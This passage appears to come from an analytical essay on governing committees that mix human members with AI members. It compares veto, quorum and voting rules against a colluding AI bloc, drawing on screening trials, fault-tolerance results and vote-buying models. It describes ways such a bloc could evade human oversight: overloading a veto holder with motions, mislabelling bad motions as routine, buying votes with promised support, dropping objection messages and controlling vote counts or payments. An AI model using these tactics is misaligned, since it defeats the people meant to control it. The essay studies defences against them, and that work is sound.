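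AI members can increase a veto holder's workload by drafting more motions. Suppose the holder has ten hours a week for reviewing motions and needs half an hour to review each one properly, which is enough time for 20. Under the charter, a motion passes unless the holder objects within a week. If the AI members start sending 80 motions a week, 60 pass without the holder having reviewed them.

If the veto holder still spots 60% of the bad motions they read, but reads only a random quarter of all motions, the veto stops 15% of the bad ones. The holder has the same right to object and may be working as carefully as before. If they read motions in the order they arrive, the AI members can make a bad motion even less likely to be vetoed by submitting it last in a busy week.

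Aghion and Tirole listed overload and urgent decisions among the things that give subordinates more real authority. A deadline after which silence counts as approval combines the two. Counting silence as an objection would stop the 60 unread motions, but if 80% of them are good, 48 good motions would fail every week. The organisation would soon be tempted to relax the rule.

Limiting the number of motions would address the cause, as long as people choose which motions to put forward. The charter could also stop the clock whenever more than 20 motions are waiting. Both measures would slow the committee, which removes some of the benefit of having AI members.

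Another option is to let routine cases pass unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI system labelled normal. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than it did without AI, and recalled 15% fewer women. In the group that used the AI system, radiologists had found only 20 cancers among nearly 155,000 mammograms with this label.

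That is a good result if the system is honest and rarely makes errors. But an AI member trying to get a bad project past the veto holder would label it routine. The label should therefore depend on something the AI members don't control, such as the size of the grant, and people should still read a random sample of the routine motions.

### Helping people judge for themselves

A committee can have the veto holder record an opinion before seeing the AI members' recommendation. PRAIM's alerts worked like this, and radiologists still changed their minds about half the time. But *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI system, whether or not it was right. The measure therefore protects against bad advice but also leads people to reject some good advice.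 Similarly, people who stick to their own answers do worse than a hybrid confirmation tree when the AI system is usually right.

There is stronger support for giving people information that the AI members don't have. The judges who were good at overriding used such information. In the trial with 1,345 additional cases, the senior readers dismissed over half of them after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI system couldn't take into account. Additional information can also mislead, as when an old image that looks much the same makes a real tumour seem harmless. In Warren and colleagues' study, the readers wrongly decided not to recall 93 women with cancer. Of these women, 75% had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about 50% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI system.

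Telling people which opinions come from an AI system also helps. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader was an AI system and in 13.6% when they didn't. A committee whose AI members draft papers for human colleagues should therefore put those members' names on the papers.

The evidence that written reasons help is mostly indirect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer mistakes from relying on an automated aid when they had to answer for their performance or accuracy. Writing down reasons is one way to make a veto holder answerable, but it achieves little if the holder asks an AI member to write them.

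AI members should give specific reasons as well. If an AI marks the wrong place on a mammogram, the reader can check the mark and reject it, even when the AI's overall verdict is right. If an AI member recommends a project because of its sales forecast, a person can check the forecast without having to judge the whole project.

Rotating the veto among several people would make it harder for AI members to learn what one holder accepts or to gain influence over that person. This measure has much weaker support than the others, and the research on judges suggests a serious drawback. If only one person in ten overrides well, a committee that has found such a person would do worse by passing the veto to someone else. The committee could instead keep the holder and rotate the people who check a sample of the holder's decisions.

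A committee can measure how well the person with the final say judges by planting test cases, which are motions with a known flaw that someone withdraws before they take effect. It needs many of them, because if the person catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%, but few committees consider enough motions in a year to hide 100 planted ones among them.

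The number of test cases can also change how people behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms in real screening, where cancer is rare, and in a study where half of the women had it. Radiologists flagged 34% of the mammograms in real screening and 59% in the study. They caught 64% of the cancers in real screening and 84% in the study, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 96% to 67%. Different radiologists read the mammograms in the two settings, which may explain some of the gap. Similarly, a veto holder who knows that many motions are tests may look vigilant during the tests but object to many good motions, and then miss more bad ones once the tests stop.

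## Which rules withstand a united AI bloc, and where failure moves

The voting rule determines how many people an AI bloc needs on its side, however well those people judge. Suppose that all four AI members of the seven-member committee collude and always vote together. This is pessimistic, since AI agents in experiments colluded only under some conditions, but a rule that withstands a united bloc also withstands a smaller or looser one.

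Two numbers are enough to compare the rules. Let a be the number of people who must vote yes for the AI bloc to pass a motion, and b the number who must vote no for it to block one. These people needn't be colluding with the bloc, because a mistaken vote helps it as much as a disloyal one.

| Rule | a (to pass a motion) | b (to stop a motion) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, four of seven | 0 | 0 |
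| Simple majority, and every person has a veto | 3 | 0 |
| Simple majority, including a majority of the people | 2 | 0 |
| Full consensus | 3 | 0 |
| People decide by majority, AI members advise | 2 | 2 |
| Three votes per person, one per AI member, seven of thirteen needed | 1 | 1 |

Under the rule that requires four yes votes, including two from the three people, the bloc can supply four votes but still needs two people to pass a motion, so a is 2. The bloc can stop a motion alone, because its four no votes leave at most three yes votes, so b is 0.

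Under the last rule in the table, the people together have nine votes and the AI members have four. The bloc needs three more votes to reach seven, and one person can supply them, so a is 1. If the bloc opposes a motion, the people can still pass it with their nine votes. But if one of them votes no, the other two have only six, so b is also 1. Both values are also 1 under the tie-breaking rule for three people and three AI members, where a human chair has both an ordinary and a casting vote.

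### The limit on both numbers

An organisation would like both numbers to be high, but raising one eventually lowers the other. The following limit is an original calculation, not a published result. It applies to h people whose votes count equally, under any rule where an extra yes vote never makes a motion fail.

Suppose the bloc votes against a motion. It needs b people to vote no as well, so if only b − 1 do, the other h − b + 1 people pass the motion by themselves. They would also pass it if the bloc voted yes, because extra yes votes never hurt. The bloc therefore never needs more than h − b + 1 people to pass a motion:

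a ≤ h − b + 1, so a + b ≤ h + 1

If b is 0, the limit still holds, because a can't exceed the number of people as long as a unanimous committee can pass a motion.

With three people on the committee, the number the AI bloc must win over to pass a motion (a) and the number it must win over to stop one (b) can add up to at most 4. So if the bloc needs all three people to pass a motion, it needs at most one person to stop a motion. Each additional person raises the limit on the sum by one, however many AI members there are.

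The gap between a + b and h + 1 measures the influence left to the AI members, because it is the number of possible human vote counts at which the bloc decides the result. With three people, there are four possible counts, from zero to three yes votes. Under simple majority, the bloc decides at all four. Under the seven-of-thirteen rule, it decides when one or two people vote yes. If the AI members only advise, their votes never decide the result.

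Under full consensus, the AI bloc decides the outcome in only one of the four cases, but in that case all three people vote yes. The AI members can therefore defeat the motions that people most clearly want.

The AI members' influence would do less harm when the people are divided. For example, a motion could pass if all three people vote yes, or if two people and at least two AI members do. Then a is 2 and b is 1, and the bloc decides only when the people split two to one in favour.

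The next table compares this rule with three others. As in the comparison of consensus rules, each member votes for 25% of bad motions and against 10% of good ones, and the AI members always vote together. In the last two columns, the AI members instead collude to pass every bad motion or to block every good one.

| Rule | Bad pass, AI honest | Good fail, AI honest | Bad pass, AI colludes | Good fail, AI colludes |
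|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three people, AI members advise | 15.6% | 2.8% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Seven of thirteen votes | 15.6% | 2.8% | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| All three people, or two people and two AI members | 5.1% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 27.1% |
| Separate majorities | 3.9% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 100% |

With honest AI members, the seven-of-thirteen rule is exactly as accurate here as leaving the decision to the people, and with colluding ones it is much less accurate. It would do better if the AI members were more accurate than a person.

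Requiring AI votes to confirm a two-to-one human majority cuts the share of bad motions that pass from 15.6% to 5.1% when the AI members are honest. A colluding bloc can't raise that share above what the people would have let through alone, but it can block about a quarter of the good motions. This assumes that the AI members don't affect how the people vote.

### What fault-tolerant computing adds

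Engineers face a similar problem when they keep copies of the same data on several servers, some of which may fail or give false answers. To read or change the data, a program contacts a quorum, a group of servers large enough to act for the whole system. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) worked out which groups can do this safely when faulty servers may behave in any way. The designer first lists the sets of servers that could fail together, for example because they run identical software. On a committee, four AI members built on one model would be such a set.

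For digitally signed data, Malkhi and Reiter require any two quorums to share a server outside the set that might fail, so that the next reader gets the latest change. They also require a quorum made up entirely of servers outside that set, so that the system keeps working.

If all the AI members may fail together, the corresponding requirements for a committee are that any two winning coalitions share at least one person and that the people can pass a motion without AI votes. This means a must be more than half the number of people and b must be at least 1.

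Of the six rules in the first table, only the one where the people decide meets both requirements. Simple majority meets neither. Full consensus and the two rules that add human approval to a simple majority fail because the people can't pass anything without an AI vote. Under the seven-of-thirteen rule, the people can act alone, but two winning coalitions may have no person in common. Outside the table, the rule that lets two AI members confirm a two-to-one human majority also meets both requirements, so a committee can meet them and still let AI members vote.

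The need for any two winning coalitions to share a person is clearest in a committee that votes by email. Suppose the people are Ana, Ben and Carla, and the committee uses the seven-of-thirteen rule. The bloc and Ana could approve an exclusive contract with one supplier while the bloc and Ben approve one with its rival. If the two coalitions had to share a person, that person would have voted for both contracts and would have a chance to notice the conflict.

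The comparison with servers is limited because an honest person, unlike a working server, may give a wrong answer. The two requirements keep the committee consistent and able to act, but they don't make its decisions good.

### Why the 3f + 1 bound answers a different question

Research on fault tolerance also contains a stricter-looking result, that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f faulty ones. Coping with four faulty AI members would therefore require a committee of at least 13, with at least nine sound members. A committee of three people and four AI members seems to fall far short of this standard.

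The bound comes from Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, who studied processors that can communicate only in pairs. Nobody knows which processors are faulty, and a faulty one can tell different things to different processors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described the same problem using generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some are traitors.

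Suppose Ana, Ben and one AI member vote by private message, and each counts the votes separately. Ana votes yes and Ben votes no. The AI member tells Ana it voted yes and tells Ben it voted no, so Ana thinks the motion has passed and Ben thinks it has failed. If Ben tells Ana that the AI member voted no, she can't tell whether Ben or the AI member is lying. Adding one more honest member solves this, because the three honest members can tell each other what they heard from the AI member, and each can go by the majority of the same three reports.

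A committee with a trusted vote count doesn't have this problem, because everyone sees the same result. Pease and colleagues also show that the bound disappears if faulty members can't falsify the messages they pass on, which digital signatures can largely ensure.

The bound also assumes that any f members might be faulty. Here the worst case is that the faulty members are the AI members, and everyone knows which members those are. Even a committee of one person and a hundred AIs could then meet both of Malkhi and Reiter's requirements, provided the person makes the decisions.

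Having 13 members would not guarantee a good decision either. The algorithms give honest members the same list of votes, and Lamport and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote from it. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. They argue that neither choice could be called bad in that case, but a committee divided over a forged application would still be wrong to fund it.

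Reliable message sharing doesn't prevent deadlock either. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, saboteurs still prevented agreement even though each had to send the same message to everyone. But the researchers had told the saboteurs they would win if time ran out, so the experiment doesn't show that saboteurs prefer deadlock to a bad decision.

### What it costs to win people over

If the bloc can't pass a motion alone, it has to win over at least one person. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a committee can cost less than bribing a single decision-maker.

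In his example, three neighbours own a green area together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which all three oppose. The sale needs two of their three votes. Say it would cost each neighbour the equivalent of £10,000. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus £10,000 if that vote is decisive.

If the other two neighbours vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns them a penny. If the other two split, a yes vote lets the sale go through, but the £10,000 makes up for the loss. Each neighbour is therefore better off voting yes either way. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies. A single owner with the same preferences would have demanded £10,000.

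Talking to each other doesn't help the neighbours unless they can make binding agreements, because each still gains a penny by voting yes. Requiring unanimity does help, because every yes vote is then decisive and the developer has to pay £30,000.

The same reasoning gives the cost of passing a bad motion in a mixed committee if the AI bloc votes yes and each person would lose £10,000.

| People the bloc needs | Open ballot | Secret ballot |
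|---|---|---|
| One of three | Almost nothing | £10,000 |
| Two of three | Almost nothing | £20,000 |
| All three | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| One named veto holder | £10,000 | £10,000 |

With an open ballot, a majority of three people can be easier to buy than one veto holder. Giving each person a veto makes it expensive for the bloc to pass bad motions, but it doesn't protect good ones, which the bloc can block without buying any votes.

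An AI bloc could make such offers without money, by promising to support a person's own projects at the next meeting. It would give up very little by doing so. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its promises, and suggests that a briber who deals with many committees over the years would keep them to protect its reputation. A bloc that votes at every meeting would have a similar reason to keep its promises.

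Few people would sell their vote for a penny, and Dal Bó's model can allow for this. If voting for a bad motion troubled each person's conscience as much as losing £1,000, winning two of the three with an open ballot would cost about £3,000. A second briber on the other side can also stop bribery from being nearly free. The model leaves out the risk that a person who is offered a bribe may report it.

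### What secret ballots change

The bribe is cheap only if the developer can tell whose vote was decisive. Dal Bó says a key condition of his result is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. With a secret ballot, the developer sees only whether the sale went through. She then has to promise two neighbours the full £10,000 each if the sale succeeds, so the cost rises from pennies to £20,000.

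But a secret ballot also hides disloyal votes from the people the members answer to. Dal Bó compares the two effects in a model where members can lose their positions over a bad decision. The public replaces only the members who voted for the decision if the ballot is open, but replaces everyone if the ballot is secret, because it can't tell who voted for the decision.

Suppose keeping the position is worth £5,000 to each of the three members. Bribing them then costs £15,000 with an open ballot and £30,000 with a secret one. If the position is worth more than £20,000 to each member, which is twice the loss from the bad decision, bribery costs the same under both ballots, but only an open ballot shows which members to remove. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless accountability is strong and the people who hold members to account are well informed.

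Secrecy is difficult with only three people. If the committee publishes the total, the bloc can subtract its own four votes and see how many people voted yes. If none or all three did, it knows how each person voted. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* models a broker who makes future bribes depend on whether a candidate's total reaches a threshold. The broker can keep voters loyal this way without seeing their individual votes, as long as the results of small groups are available. A committee should therefore announce only whether a motion passed.

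Even with a secret ballot, if the bloc votes yes and one named person has a veto, the result shows how that person voted. Voters may also doubt that a ballot is secret when it is. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that politicians can weaken voters' confidence in secrecy just by offering to buy votes. People on a mixed committee would have good reason to doubt ballot secrecy if AI agents ran the voting software.

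### Deadlock

Three of the rules in the first table make it harder for the bloc to pass motions but still let it block any motion. Under these rules, failure moves from making bad decisions to not making needed ones. The bloc could block motions to bargain for concessions, especially if the default outcome suits it.

This kind of leverage is hard to remove. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules, which stops a single approver from blocking an extension. But if there are only three approvers, two can still block it together and make demands of the third.

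A supermajority rule also creates blocking coalitions. Aarne and Petrie say that if an update needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k votes to block it alone, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If a committee of seven needs five yes votes, two no votes still leave five, so blocking takes three.

They also present the case for accepting deadlock. Under a system that stops without everyone's consent, AI development continues only while all the major powers agree to it, and a cautious minority could use its leverage to demand more safety. Deadlock may be the safest way to fail for a committee that decides whether to release dangerous software, but when a hospital committee deadlocks over replacing faulty equipment, the equipment stays in place.

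A total deadlock is easy to notice, but a bloc that approves 19 motions and defeats the one that matters to it is harder to spot. The charter could let the organisation's owners decide any motion that all the human members support but the AI members defeat. This would keep the AI members from having the last word without letting the human members override them in every dispute.

### Counting votes and carrying out decisions

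The values of a and b hold only if the count is honest. If the AI members control the software that counts the votes, both are effectively 0 under every rule.

Signed votes make a false count easier to detect, because if the committee publishes every member's signed vote, anyone can check the signatures and add up the total. But as Pease and colleagues point out, a faulty processor that can't alter a signed message may still refuse to pass it on. Lamport and colleagues assume that the generals notice when a message is missing and treat it as an order to retreat. In a committee where silence counts as consent, an AI system that handles the email could defeat a veto by losing the message. The veto holder therefore needs a person to confirm that the objection has arrived.

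Publishing signed votes also lets the bloc see whose vote was decisive, which makes cheap bribes possible again. Three people could instead vote on paper and count the ballots together, away from the AI members. Each could check the count, and the bloc would learn only the result unless one of the three told it more.

Even an honest count achieves little if nobody carries out the decision. The people may vote to end a project's funding, but if an AI agent runs the payment system, the money stops only when that agent acts. Aarne and Petrie describe similar problems that can arise after approvers agree on new rules for AI chips. A chip owner could install the new rules, prove this to the others and then secretly return to the old version. If the chips prevent that, a state could still update last and keep breaking the new rules until then.

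One proposal is for chips to report which version they are running, and for approvers' signing devices to number each approval so that two conflicting approvals can't both be valid. An owner could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. A committee could number its decisions in the same way and have its bank release money only for the latest valid one. Someone outside the committee would also need to check that payments stopped, because the minutes would record only the vote to stop them.

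### Appointing members and amending the charter

An AI bloc may not need to defeat a rule if it can change who votes or how the rule works. Suppose a committee has three people and four AI systems. Each person can veto funding, but any four members can amend the charter. The AI systems can then abolish the veto without any person's support and fund whatever they like.

Requiring human approval for amendments closes this route, but if b is still 0, the AI members can block any change that would reduce their power. The people then could not correct a mistake in the original design. An organisation can avoid both problems by leaving amendments to its owners or to a vote of the people alone.

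Aarne and Petrie discuss the more ambitious approach of limiting what future rules may contain. They think it would be hard to write a precise ban on rules that unfairly favour particular states. A one-way rule is simpler, and their example is a system whose rules can only become more permissive over time. A committee's charter could similarly allow amendments to reduce the AI members' voting power but never to increase it. But the organisation couldn't later give more voting power to AI members that had proved trustworthy.

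Letting members change the voting rule can also protect a committee. Dal Bó adds a step in which the neighbours, after hearing the developer's offers, vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the sale. If all three have to support this change, the developer can prevent it and buy the land for £10,000. She has to pay £20,000 if two are enough, and £30,000 if any one neighbour can make the change alone. But the last version gives every neighbour a veto over everything, which Dal Bó thinks would make most real committees ineffective. In a mixed committee, only the people should have this right, or the AI members could use it to block motions too.

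Under some rules, a united AI bloc can gain control by growing. If three people have three votes each, AI members have one each, and a motion needs more than half of all votes, ten AI members voting together can pass a motion that all three people oppose. An organisation that adds AI members gradually could reach this point without anyone deciding to give them control. If the rule instead requires two of the three people to agree, the AI members cannot pass a motion alone, however many there are.

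Such a rule makes the choice of people more important. If the AI members can vote on human appointments, they can favour candidates likely to agree with them. At Samruk-Kazyna, the government appoints the whole board, so SKAI has no say in its membership. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, the manufacturer stores the approvers' digital keys in each chip during assembly. This makes it hard to add a friendly approver later, but presumably also to remove a bad one.

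### When moving the failure is a gain

Adding a human veto can't by itself let more bad motions through, because it only removes ways to pass them. Compared with a simple majority that the bloc controls, even a careless veto holder will block more bad motions, along with some good ones.

The human veto holder, now the weak point, may also be easier to monitor than the AI members. Collusion is hard to detect from the AI members' messages, and there may be thousands of them. A veto holder makes a limited number of decisions, and organisations have long experience of checking people for bribes and conflicts of interest. They can replace the holder without redesigning the committee.

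How much the organisation has to watch depends on the rule. If the committee has h people and the bloc needs a of their votes, at least h − a + 1 people have to hold out to block a bad motion. Under the seven-of-thirteen rule, all three people have to hold out, so the organisation has to worry about each of them. If the bloc needs two people's votes, two have to hold out. If each person has a veto, any one of them is enough, but if only one named person has a veto, that person has to hold out.

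Adding a human veto does harm if it leads the organisation to give up a better safeguard. Suppose outside auditors cancel half of the bad projects that the bloc pushes through. The organisation then appoints a veto holder who has too many motions to read and stops only 15% of the bad ones. With both safeguards in place, the share of bad projects that survive falls from 50% to 42.5%. It rises to 85% if the organisation drops the auditors because it thinks the veto makes them unnecessary.
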